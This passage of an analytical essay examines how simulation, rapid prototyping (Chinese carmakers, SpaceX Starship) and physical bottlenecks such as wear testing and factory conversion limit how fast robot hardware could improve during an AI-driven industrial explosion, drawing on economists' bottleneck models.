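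Products have also become more complicated. Cars had very little software in 1985. They now have enough that McKinsey estimates a carmaker can save 3 to 10 months by developing it separately from the hardware and updating it after the sale. Airliners gained composite structures and much more software over the same period. The FAA also checks Boeing's work more closely now.

It is hard to say how much time each of these changes added, because nobody has developed the same aircraft both with and without simulation. A 787 designed by 1970s methods might have taken longer than 89 months, or been too heavy to sell. Simulation may therefore have saved time on airliners, but the record shows that other work took up at least as much time as it saved.

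### Finding faults before the first prototype

Simulation can also help engineers find faults earlier. In *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving*, Thomke and Fujimoto (1998) use the term front-loading for finding and solving problems earlier in a project. Engineers can do this, they write, by passing on what they learned from earlier projects or by using technologies such as simulation to find new problems sooner.

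Fujimoto and Takeishi (2001) report in *Automobiles* that some Japanese carmakers aimed to solve about 80 per cent of a car's problems before building the first prototype. They combined three-dimensional models and simulation with early design reviews and records of past mistakes. The records were hard to introduce because engineers had to write down what had gone wrong and get the next team to use it.

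Solving 80 per cent of the problems early doesn't remove 80 per cent of the prototype cycles. Suppose a new car has 100 faults, and each cycle reveals half of those that remain. The number falls to 50, 25, 12 and then 6, so it takes four cycles to get down to about six. If simulation removes 80 faults first, the number falls from 20 to 10 and then 5, so the company still needs two cycles to reach a similar result.

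If the company became overconfident and built only one round of prototypes, about ten faults would reach customers instead of six, even though simulation had worked as intended. The real number could be higher, because the faults that simulation misses may also be the hardest to find in a test.

Something like this may have happened at Toyota. Brian Lyons, a safety and quality manager at its American sales company, said in Machine Design's *Digital Prototypes?* that Toyota had used more simulation and built fewer prototypes to cut costs. Then, he said, "We started seeing problems we never had before." One was a warning light that kept coming on in the 2001 to 2003 Prius, and Toyota extended the warranty. This is one manager's explanation, and the Prius was also an unusually new kind of car, which may have contributed to the problems.

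Finding faults earlier can save time even if the number of tests stays the same. A company that corrects a fault in a door pillar in simulation can build its first prototype with the corrected part and use the test to look for other faults. If the fault is first found in the prototype, much of that test cycle goes to finding a problem that engineers could have solved months before.

### How Chinese carmakers do it

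Simulation is probably the largest single part of the Chinese advantage, but less than half of it. McKinsey estimates how many months companies can save in each of six ways:

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More efficient testing and development, including simulation | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3–4 |
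| Preparing tools sooner | 1–4 |
| Simpler product ranges and more shared parts | 1–3 |
| Faster management decisions | 1–3 |

These add up to between 18 and 35 months. At the midpoint of each range, the first row accounts for 38 per cent of the total. The consultancy AlixPartners gives a similar share: it estimates that AI-driven design and testing could save up to eight months of a five-year programme and close about a third of the gap to the leading Chinese companies. Both consultancies sell advice to carmakers, and both figures are estimates of what is possible rather than measured results. McKinsey says Chinese companies do 65 per cent of their testing virtually, compared with 40 to 50 per cent elsewhere, a difference that seems too small to halve a schedule on its own.

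Development speed depends heavily on suppliers and on doing work in parallel. About 45 per cent of the Twingo's components came from China, and a Renault executive said that suppliers there delivered prototype parts almost immediately. In Autocar Professional's *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times*, an unnamed executive describes a fairly big change to one model, for which Western engineers wanted 24 months. Their Chinese colleagues thought they could do it in six by testing different elements at the same time. Parallel testing needs more equipment and carries some risk, but it doesn't require better simulation.

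Long working hours probably help too, though figures for their effect are hard to find. Suppose engineers' working time determines half of a programme's schedule, and they work 60 hours a week instead of 40. That half goes 1.5 times as fast, and by the formula above the whole programme goes 1.2 times as fast. A 48-month programme would then take 40 months, which is still far from 24 months.

Some companies are also faster because they test less. AlixPartners found that Chinese electric-car makers drive about 600,000 kilometres in durability tests on average, compared with about 3 million for foreign brands, according to TechSpot. Stephen Dyer, a partner at the firm, said that to meet a launch date, Chinese companies may go ahead before finishing all their checks. They can correct software over the internet after the sale, but not mechanical faults such as a weak hinge.

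According to the Korean news report *中 신차 개발 5년서 2년으로 단축...안전·품질 검증 우려 커져* (설, 2026), one electric-car maker physically tested a door handle for only 2,000 of the required 10,000 operations and simulated the other 8,000. This use of simulation is doubtful because wear builds up with use, so the last 8,000 operations are the most likely to reveal a problem. A model that predicts them needs wear data from similar handles.

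### Quality and the new Chinese rules

Some evidence suggests that faster development has harmed quality, but it is incomplete. Caixin Global's *Chinese Automakers' Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) links fast launches to more reliability problems and a loss of customers' trust. Li Fenggang, who runs Hyundai's joint venture in Beijing, a competitor of the fast companies, warned that buyers could end up doing the testing. But these reports don't compare failure rates between cars that took two years to develop and cars that took four, and many of the cars are too new for anyone to know how they will hold up after ten years.

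From January 2027, Chinese regulators will require new petrol cars to complete at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests before they go on sale, and electric and plug-in hybrid cars at least 15,000, according to Caixin Global's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026). Carscoops reports a proposal to raise the requirement for electric and plug-in hybrid cars to 30,000 kilometres as well. Even that distance would hardly slow development, because a test car that covers 1,000 kilometres a day would complete it in a month.

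A draft rule published on 10 October 2026 could have a much larger effect. According to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026), it would require at least a year of environmental validation for new models, presumably so that they are tested in both summer and winter. Using more test cars can shorten a mileage test, but it would not shorten this year of validation. The Chinese industry hopes that AI will cut development to 18 months. If the final rule requires a full year with physical cars before approval, a company with that target would have six months to develop a testable car from scratch.

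## Building many prototypes quickly instead

Simulation shortens a prototype cycle by removing the building step. A company can instead keep building prototypes, but build them so cheaply and so often that it can afford to lose them. Engineers test each one until something breaks, then use the measurements to correct both the design and their models of it.

The best-known example is Starship, a rocket that SpaceX wants to make fully reusable. Its booster has 33 Raptor engines, and its upper stage, called the ship, has six.

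### Fifteen flights

SpaceX first planned to build the rocket from carbon fibre but switched to stainless steel around the end of 2018. Musk said steel cost $3 a kilogram and carbon fibre $135. Welders can also alter a steel tank quickly, and engineers already know how strong steel is, so SpaceX could start flying without years of tests on small samples.

Between 2019 and 2021 the company made eleven test flights with prototypes of the ship alone, from tethered hops to flights of about 10 kilometres. It lost the first four ships that went that high and landed the fifth intact.

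Since April 2023 SpaceX has launched the complete rocket 15 times, on average once every three months. Each rocket has 39 Raptor engines, and more than 50 engines have been used twice, so about 530 different Raptors have flown. SpaceX fires each engine on a test stand before installing it, so it must also have fired engines there well over 500 times.

By the usual count, ten Starship launches succeeded and five failed. SpaceX aimed most of the first 13 flights just short of orbit, so that a disabled ship would fall into the sea by itself. On its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 working satellites. SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine had shut down during the ascent, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). In November a ship spent most of a day in orbit and returned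 to Texas, where the mechanical arms of its launch tower caught it, as Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too, but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico.

The flights fall into three versions of the rocket:

| Version | Flights | Ship | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (2023–24) | 6 | Lost three times, then came down under control three times | Lost three times, then came down under control three times |
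| Block 2 (2025) | 5 | Lost three times, then came down under control twice | Caught twice, lost once, then came down under control twice |
| Block 3 (2026) | 4 | Came down under control four times | Lost twice, then came down under control twice |

### Failures that came back

SpaceX usually solved its landing problems within a few flights of the same version, but a redesign often brought new losses. The first Block 2 ship leaked propellant and caught fire in January 2025. SpaceX concluded that the ship had vibrated several times more strongly in flight than in ground tests. Seven weeks later the company lost the next ship at about the same point in the flight, but traced that loss to an engine fault. The third ship also leaked and lost control in space.

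These flights revealed faults slowly because a fault that ends a flight early prevents later ones from appearing. SpaceX wanted to see how well the Block 2 ship withstood the heat of re-entry, but no Block 2 ship re-entered under control until August 2025, seven months after the first one flew.

Restarting the booster's engines has been a longer-running problem. The booster has to relight some of them to turn back after separating from the ship, and again to land. Engines failed during these burns on the third flight, in 2024, and two didn't relight on the eighth. On the 12th, in May 2026, only 20 engines relit for the turn, and The Space Review suggested that one failing engine might have damaged its neighbours. Nine weeks later, the next booster lit ten of the 13 engines it needed for landing, lost five of those, and hit the water at high speed. Two years of flights hadn't made restarts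 reliable, though the 2026 failures weren't simply repeats of the 2024 one, because Block 3 had introduced a new version of the Raptor.

SpaceX also uses simulation. In 2015, its engineers presented their own program for simulating combustion in the Raptor engine. The company's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), bases its rockets' payload figures on simulations. Test flights can correct such models. On the ninth flight, SpaceX deliberately brought a used booster down at a steeper angle to the air, and it broke up when its engines relit. The company found that the forces were higher than predicted and chose a gentler angle for later flights. Reuters reporters Roulette and Wang write that test failures have led to hundreds of design changes.

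### Rockets that reached orbit first time

NASA developed its Space Launch System (SLS) in nearly the opposite way, with years of analysis and ground tests before the first flight. Congress ordered the rocket in October 2010 and wanted it ready by the end of 2016. It first flew in November 2022, reached orbit, and sent an empty capsule around the Moon. By then it had cost about $24 billion.

Starship had cost more than $15 billion by May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). It reached orbit seven years after its first hops and ten years after September 2016, when Musk presented the design that became Starship. That is somewhat faster and cheaper than SLS, but the two projects differ in much more than how they tested. SLS reuses Space Shuttle technology, and NASA discards the whole rocket after each flight. NASA also had to develop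 it within Congress's annual budgets.

NASA could hardly have copied SpaceX's method with this rocket. NASA's inspector general estimated that each SLS costs about $2.2 billion to build, so 13 test flights before the first orbit would have cost nearly $29 billion. A rocket that expensive has to work on its first flight, and making sure of that takes years.

New Glenn may be a better comparison. Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin announced it in the same month as Musk's presentation, and it also has a reusable booster and a private owner. It reached orbit on its first flight, in January 2025, 20 months before Starship, and landed its booster on the second, that November. Starship is much larger, and recovering the ship from orbit is a harder goal than anything New Glenn attempted. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that many test flights are the quickest way to orbit. Test flights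 seem more useful for learning to re-enter and land, because ground tests can't reproduce those conditions together.

SpaceX also flew Starship far less often than it wanted, with five flights in 2025 against a target of 25, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. The same speed-up formula applies here as to simulation, because building rockets faster saves little time once redesigns, investigations and launch pads limit the flight rate. SpaceX spent about $3 billion developing Starship in 2025, or $600 million per flight, though much of that presumably paid for engineers and test sites it would have needed anyway.

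### Eight designs, one round or three

SpaceX usually has its next rockets under construction while one is flying, so it can apply only some of the lessons from that flight to them. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) analyse the trade-off between parallel and sequential testing mathematically in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*. Parallel tests save calendar time, but engineers need more of them because they can't use the result of one to plan another.

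Suppose engineers want the thinnest bracket that will hold a certain load. They have eight designs, from 1 to 8 millimetres thick, and already know that the thickest holds. They can test the other seven at once and have the answer after one round. Or they can test one at a time, starting with the 4-millimetre bracket. If it holds, the answer is 4 millimetres or less, and if it breaks, the answer is 5 or more, so four candidates remain either way. A second test leaves two and a third leaves one. As a compromise, they can test the 3- and 6-millimetre brackets together, then one or two more in a second round.

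This works because each result is also evidence about the other thicknesses. If the eight designs are unrelated and exactly one works, a failed test rules out only the design tested.

| Plan | Eight thicknesses | Eight unrelated designs |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7 tests, 1 round | 8 tests, 1 round |
| Up to two rounds | 3.75 tests on average, 2 rounds | 6 tests and 1.5 rounds on average |
| One at a time | 3 tests, 3 rounds | 4.5 tests and 4.5 rounds on average |

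The best plan depends on the price of a prototype and the cost of delay. If each round costs the company $1 million in lost time and each bracket costs p million, the three plans for the thicknesses cost

7p + 1, 3.75p + 2 and 3p + 3

million dollars. Testing everything at once is cheapest if a prototype costs less than about $310,000, and testing one at a time is cheapest above about $1.3 million. Between those prices, two rounds are best. A hand-built crash car at $1 million would fall in this middle range, and a cheap plastic part would be far below it.

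Loch and colleagues also find that unreliable tests favour the parallel approach. If each bracket test has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, three tests in a row are all correct only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), and an early mistake sends the later tests into the wrong half of the range. With seven parallel tests, engineers may spot the mistake, because a 5-millimetre bracket should not break if a 4-millimetre one holds.

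Dividing a product into parts that engineers can test separately saves even more. Two parts with eight versions each can be combined in 64 ways, but engineers only need to test 16 versions. SpaceX benefits from this when it runs a Raptor engine on a stand. The saving disappears if the parts affect each other, and an engine that restarts well on a stand may not do so beside 32 others in a falling booster.

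### What GAO found at 14 companies

Many companies combine simulation with frequent prototypes. GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023) describes how 14 of them, including SpaceX, NVIDIA, Siemens and the lorry maker Volvo Group, develop products that contain both hardware and software. They start from a general need instead of a fixed specification. Then, in overlapping cycles, they model a design, check it with digital and physical prototypes, and prepare for production. Users give feedback throughout.

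The aim is a "minimum viable product", which has just enough functions for customers to find it valuable. If a function threatens the schedule, the company postpones or drops it. Once the hardware is good enough, the engineers stop changing it and add further functions through software. This approach probably saves as much time as any testing method, but it is harder to use for an aircraft because the maker can't postpone the requirement that the wing carry ultimate load.

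Danfoss, a Danish maker of motor drives and hydraulic equipment, told GAO that its average time to market had fallen from more than 35 months in 2017 to less than 20 in 2021. The company plans its work in periods of two or three weeks and adjusts the plan after each one. Danfoss measures time to market only from the point when it has drawn up an initial business case, and the figures don't separate the effect of prototypes from that of better planning.

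GAO's choice of companies limits what its study can prove. GAO selected them using well-known rankings and awards, financial success and type of industry, so companies that worked the same way and failed would not be in the sample. It then interviewed the companies' own representatives and let the companies check its summaries for accuracy. Most of the 14 make electronics or software, and only SpaceX, Volkswagen's American arm and Volvo Group mainly make vehicles.

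GAO's *Leading Practices* (2025), a follow-up on eight leading companies, found that they make their largest investments only after validating a design. SpaceX has taken more risk with Starship. Roulette and Wang cite Hans Koenigsmann, a former senior SpaceX engineer, on the risk of building the factory before the product is settled. SpaceX seems to recognise this risk in its own rules. Its prospectus describes a five-step method, known internally as "The Algorithm", that ends with automating "only proven processes".

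### Where the strategy breaks down

The strategy needs test vehicles that a company can afford to lose. When SpaceX was learning to land the boosters of its earlier rocket, the Falcon 9, customers had already paid for the launches and the boosters would otherwise have fallen into the sea, so a failed landing cost the company little. Starship's test flights now carry satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, which should have a similar effect. An airliner maker has no comparable way to offset the cost of a prototype.

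A failure can also destroy more than the prototype. Before Starship's first launch, SpaceX fired the booster's engines on the pad at about half thrust and concluded that the concrete underneath would survive one launch. At full thrust, the engines dug a crater and threw debris over the site. SpaceX had to rebuild much of the pad and install a water-cooled steel plate, and the next launch came seven months later.

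Failures that endanger people set a stricter limit. When Starship broke up on its seventh and eighth flights, in early 2025, debris fell near Caribbean islands and air traffic controllers diverted airliners. Rockets that carry crews also need a failure rate too low to measure with a few flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one flight in 100 fails, SpaceX would need 299 flights in a row without a failure, which is also the number of coupons needed for an A-basis value. That would take 75 years at one flight every three months, or 12 years at 25 flights a year. Until SpaceX flies much more often, most of the evidence that Starship is safe for a crew will have to come from analysis and ground tests.

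Building prototypes frequently also does little to help with slow wear, for the same reason that extra machines barely shorten an endurance test. SpaceX wants Starship to fly several times a day, but no booster has flown more than twice and no ship more than once. SpaceX has reflown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, but it reached that number only in 2026, nine years after it first reflew a booster.

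## What this implies for hardware improvement in an industrial explosion

SpaceX can accept losing prototypes because its factory keeps making them. In an industrial explosion, robots would build the factories as well, so engineers might have far more prototypes than any company has now. How much faster their hardware would improve depends on how much of the remaining work takes labour and how much just takes time.

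### Copying robots and improving them

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through phones, and this direction might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines do most of the building, and their number could double within days or weeks. The experience of car and aircraft makers is mainly relevant to the second stage.

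The paper estimates in two ways how long the first doubling of the number of robots would take. American manufacturers add value each year worth about half of their buildings and machines, so factories that made only more factories would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Working day and night under good AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but the extra factories would take longer, so this estimate is also about a year. The main text gives the doubling time as "the order of a year", while the appendix gives it as "a few years".

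Denain and Rivière (2026) give this some support in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They find that a wartime-like jump in demand could double the yearly output of established types, such as robot arms, every 10 to 16 months, even though they assume human managers and workers and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

Forethought's estimates assume that robots make only more robots and factories. A co-author conceded, in the comments on *The industrial explosion*, the forum version of the note, that each doubling would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80 per cent of output, as they do today.

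Making more robots of the same design needs no new prototypes. If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Growth accelerates only if each robot takes less work to build, and halving that work lets the number grow twice as fast. Judging by how costs fell in other industries as production grew, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the work per robot halves. The figure is three doublings for the American economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips, but Forethought considers the chip figure an outlier and found no trustworthy figure for robots.

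If the stock doubles in the first year and its growth rate stays constant, a thousandfold increase takes about ten years. If better hardware doubles the growth rate after every doubling of the stock, the same increase takes about two years. It takes 5.4 years if the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, and 7.5 years if it doubles after every fifth. Better hardware could therefore save between two and a half and eight years.

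These cost curves relate improvement to the quantity produced, but in most of the industries they are based on, production took years to double, which gave engineers time to test one design and start on the next. If the number of robots doubles in a year, and later in three months, engineers would have to achieve the same improvement in far less time. Forethought assumes in a footnote that twice as many robots allow twice as much research, because they supply more data and can run more experiments. It is unclear whether more experiments can make up for the shorter time.

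### The argument for fast iteration

The case for fast iteration rests on three premises: AI makes design and simulation almost free, robots build and test many prototypes in parallel, and machines that only other machines use need less proof of safety.

Car and aircraft makers already have fairly cheap simulation. BMW, for example, ran 90,000 crash simulations for one car. Yet established Western carmakers have cut development time by only a little over a quarter in forty years. They used part of the gain to meet more crash rules and add features, and the rest of the schedule was work that simulation didn't touch. A robot maker in a hurry could skip the extra rules and features, and AI could do much of the human work around a simulation, such as designing the production tools.

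A better engineer might also need fewer tests. One commenter on the forum version pointed out that modern engineers can build a rope bridge for 100 people at the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Forethought's side replied that an AI that learned ten times as much from each robot would get a one-off head start and then improve at the same pace per doubling, but later accepted that the pace might be higher too. The bridge is a favourable example, because the physics of hanging ropes is well understood and rope is easy to test to breaking point. Boeing's engineers had far better tools in 2009 and still missed the weakness in the 787's wing joint.

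Parallel testing would be much easier with robots than with cars. A humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000, compared with more than $1 million for a hand-built crash prototype, and other robots could set up the tests. Extra machines are especially useful in tests for random failures. A test that requires 30,000 machine-hours without a failure takes 100 machines almost two weeks, but would take 100,000 robots 18 minutes. Extra machines do little to shorten a test for wear.

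Machines that carry nobody would need less safety testing. Without a pilot, the T-7A trainer would have needed no ejection seat, and a car that carried nobody would need few crash tests. However, most of the late faults in digitally designed aircraft, such as the A380's short cables and the F-35's hook, also stopped the machine from doing its job. A robot maker would have to find and fix faults like these even if nobody could get hurt. People will also work beside the early robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, predicts that the industrial explosion will start fairly gradually because it assumes that humans must help build the first general-purpose robots.

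### The argument for slower iteration

Some of the hardware that robots need doesn't exist yet. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares robot hands with human ones. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has an advertised 17 touch sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift 20 kilograms with one hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold only 9. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding possible remedies, including skins that sense pressure and materials that contract like muscle when a current runs through them.

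Engineers have no validated models of such materials. As with a new composite, they would have to measure how an artificial muscle behaves, and how much it varies between batches, before relying on a simulation of it. AI can suggest candidates. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones says Google DeepMind's GNoME program proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were known before. But he calls such a discovery "often the beginning and not the end" of research, since somebody still has to find out whether the material is useful.

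A new muscle or gear also has to last. The Inference article argues that simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how a touch sensor survives a month of intense use. Endurance tests may be harder to speed up for robots than for aircraft. Fatigue rigs save time largely by skipping the hours in which little happens to an airframe, but a factory robot that works day and night, as Forethought assumes, has almost no such hours. Engineers would have to speed up the tests with heavier loads or more heat instead. One reliability specialist considered a tenfold acceleration reasonable, and at that rate testing a year of use would still take about five weeks.

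Then the factory has to change. Denain and Rivière estimate that with unlimited money a new factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, while converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Suppliers have to change too. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, and the world currently makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A company that replaced its motors and reducers with artificial muscles would avoid this limit, but somebody would have to build an artificial muscle industry from almost nothing. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, with massive government funding.

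### Heavier parts, spare parts and better models

Robot makers could avoid some of these tests by making parts stronger than their calculations require. Extra metal makes an aircraft burn more fuel on every flight, but 20 kilograms of extra steel in a robot bolted to the floor costs about $60 at the price Musk quoted for Starship's steel. That much steel can make up for a large error in a strength calculation. Oversizing can also make parts last longer. By the standard formula, a ball bearing's life grows with the cube of its load rating, so a bearing rated for 26 per cent more load lasts twice as long. The method works less well for a walking robot or a fast arm, where heavier limbs need stronger motors, and it doesn't help with a touch sensor that gradually loses sensitivity.

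A factory can also replace worn parts overnight, so its robots don't need joints that last as long as the rest of the machine. There is a limit to this, because spare parts take up production that could have gone into new robots. Suppose the joints make up a tenth of a robot's price and wear out every 2,000 hours. A robot that never stops then uses up 44 per cent of its own price in joints each year. A stock that would otherwise double every year grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or 0.693, so with this wear the doubling time becomes

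ln 2 / (0.693 − 0.438) ≈ 2.7 years

If the robots' joints last 20,000 hours, the stock of robots doubles in about 13 months, and longer-lasting joints would shorten that by less than a month. When the stock doubles every year, half of the robots are less than a year old, so their makers would have little reason to prove that a design lasts for decades, as aircraft makers must.

Robots already in use could supply the rest of the evidence. A company could run the first few hundred robots of a new design harder than the others and correct later ones when something breaks. Boeing did something similar with its 787 test airframe, which it kept ahead of the busiest aircraft in service by simulating more flights than they had flown. The company would not have to wait for testing to finish before expanding production, but it could build many faulty robots before the fault appears.

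AI might also produce much better physical models. In the Inference article, the crux is whether simulations could become good enough for hardware design to happen entirely on computers. Large numbers of AI researchers with robot laboratories could measure friction, fatigue and wear far more thoroughly than people have. Designs made from familiar materials would then need fewer tests, just as Boeing's experience with one composite tail reduced the need for a pre-production test of the next. But the measurements would themselves require a large programme of physical tests, some of which would take as long as the wear they measure. Computing power is also a constraint. If it doubled every year and the methods stayed the same, it would take ten years before engineers could fully calculate turbulence at ten times the Reynolds number possible today.

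### Nine months of physical work

Suppose a new generation of robot now takes 24 months from first design to volume production. Nine of those months are physical work that AI can't shorten: five to make tools and convert the production line, and four to run 100 robots in a wear test. If AI did everything else instantly, a generation would still take nine months, so hardware would improve at most 24/9, or about 2.7, times as fast. In those nine months, a stock of robots that doubles every year would grow by a factor of 2^(9/12), or about 1.7.

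The second figure shows the danger of skipping the wait. If every factory switched to a new design at the start of the nine months, about 40 per cent of all robots would be of that design at the end. If the stock were doubling every three months, it would grow eightfold in that time, and the share would be 88 per cent. A fault like the contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney's engines could then affect most of the robots in the world.

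To see how the nine months affect growth, suppose also that each generation makes robots 16 per cent cheaper to build. After four generations, robots cost half as much to build and the growth rate has doubled.

| Physical work per generation | Maximum speed-up | Growth of the stock in that time, if it doubles yearly | Time for the stock to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 times | 1.2-fold | 3.4 years |
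| 6 months | 4 times | 1.4-fold | 5 years |
| 9 months | 2.7 times | 1.7-fold | 6.3 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 2-fold | 7 years |
| 18 months | 1.3 times | 2.8-fold | 8 years |
| 24 months | None | 4-fold | 9 years |

With no hardware improvement, the figure in the last column would be ten years. Slow hardware development therefore wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion if robots could really copy themselves every year. Cutting a hardware generation from 24 months to nine shortens the nine-year total by less than three years, because most of the growth comes from copying.

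Physical delays matter much more at the extreme speeds that Forethought considers possible later. It estimates that sunlight could power about a billion times as many humanoids as people had built by 2025. With nine-month generations, the stock would reach that size after about ten years, when it would be doubling every six or seven weeks. If the growth rate instead doubled with every three doublings of the stock, regardless of how long they took, the stock would reach that size in about six years, when it would be doubling in less than a day. To sustain that growth, engineers would have to halve the cost of a robot in about two days by the end.

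Companies can also overlap product generations, as SpaceX does when it builds the next rockets before the current one has flown. If a robot maker started a new generation every three months, it would launch new models at that pace. But each generation would begin without test results from the two before it, so the engineers might repeat a mistake twice before they learned of it.

### Economists on bottlenecks

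Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does a similar calculation for research in general. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among many tasks, and weak results in one hold back the whole project. How strongly they do so varies between fields, and Jones takes a typical value from a study of hundreds of them. If AI then became infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, progress would speed up by a factor of

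1/(1 − s)²

For a third of the budget, that is 2.25, whereas the formula for speeding up part of a schedule would give only 1.5. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks.

If the nine months in the robot example stood for nine twenty-fourths of a budget, this formula would allow a speed-up of about 7 instead of 2.7. Which figure is closer depends on what takes up the nine months. A second crew can help convert a production line faster, but it can't make a bearing wear out sooner. Jones's model doesn't include tasks with a fixed duration, so the lower figure is the better guide for wear tests.

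Jones also finds that the share of human tasks that AI can take over matters more than how capable it is. With a third of the budget already going to machines, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of the human tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold. If it took over 90 per cent, the limit would be 225-fold. Jones expects large gains in software and possibly modest ones in fields that involve many experiments, such as drug development. Capable robots would also do much of the experimental work, so progress in robot hardware could speed up more than progress in those fields would with AI alone.

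Other economists disagree about how soon automation will reach the last bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an American economy in which the slowest tasks limit output. If automation continues at its historical pace, yearly growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last of these tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) likewise concludes that growth can't speed up until the vast majority of such tasks are automated.

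Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about speed. Davidson also co-wrote Forethought's note. In their simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and automation advances by 5 per cent in other sectors. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites similar work and adds estimates, from historical data, of how strongly AI research responds to extra effort. Those estimates suggest that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But they come from AI research, where experiments are run on computers, so they are weak evidence of how fast robots would improve.

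In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They also criticise people who point to a bottleneck without asking how it could be eased. In medicine, for example, where clinical trials take years, they want to know the obstacles to testing drugs on computers and how regulators could work differently.

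Robot makers could examine their nine months in the same way. If two of those months were spent waiting for an inspector, a rule change could remove them, much as Germany's motor transport authority has begun to accept simulated crashes, but the months spent testing for wear would remain. Forethought deliberately leaves human bottlenecks out of its estimates, so part of the disagreement arises because one side is estimating what robots could physically do and the other what societies would let them do. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case for the early years, when people still own the land, issue the permits and do much of the building. Their argument would be weaker if robots came to run whole supply chains with little human involvement.

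### Where aircraft and cars are poor analogies

Engineers can design a factory around its robots. They can keep the temperature steady, put each part in the same place every time and slow down a task that causes trouble. A robot maker therefore has far fewer conditions to test than the maker of an airliner, which has to cope with whatever weather it meets.

Software can also make up for crude robot hardware, though it can't make up for a wing that is too weak. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has robots doing precise work with simple grippers. A reader of the Inference article recalled a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remotely controlled robot cleaning a messy house. If today's machines can already do much more with a better operator, AI could improve them a good deal before anyone needs a new prototype.

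Small robots may be a better guide than cars. Chinese companies have cut the price of four-legged robots to less than a tenth of that charged by the American pioneer Boston Dynamics, and sell the simplest for about $1,600. Production of such robots doubled every ten months between 2022 and 2025. These figures don't show how long each new design took, but a company can wear out hundreds of the simplest robots for less than the cost of one hand-built crash-test car.

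Robots are harder to simulate than aircraft in one respect. A wing in cruise touches only air, but a robot hand constantly grips, rubs and bumps into things, and friction and wear are difficult to calculate.

An industrial explosion would also have to reproduce more than robots. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* describes manufacturing as an almost invisible and unimaginably complex system, and rejects the picture of hordes of robots building more robots. That system includes steelworks, chemical plants and chip factories, which are closer to airliners than to robot arms, because companies build few of them and can't afford to wreck one to learn from it. Forethought acknowledges that if one kind of equipment improves more slowly than the rest, it could hold back everything else.

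Commenters on the forum version proposed two candidates, one of which was mines. These take about two and a half years to build, after nearly two years of planning and permits. Forethought's side replied that this delay needn't slow growth, since robots could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That works for copying, because the builders already know how to dig a mine, but they would have to decide years ahead which metals the robots will need, while the robots' design is still changing.

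The other was solar power. Today's panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a factory that ran on them couldn't double faster than that, however good its robots were. Another commenter answered that no law of physics requires this, since some living plants double their mass in days. A panel made with much less material would take less time to generate the energy used to make it, but engineers would have to find out whether it survives a storm.
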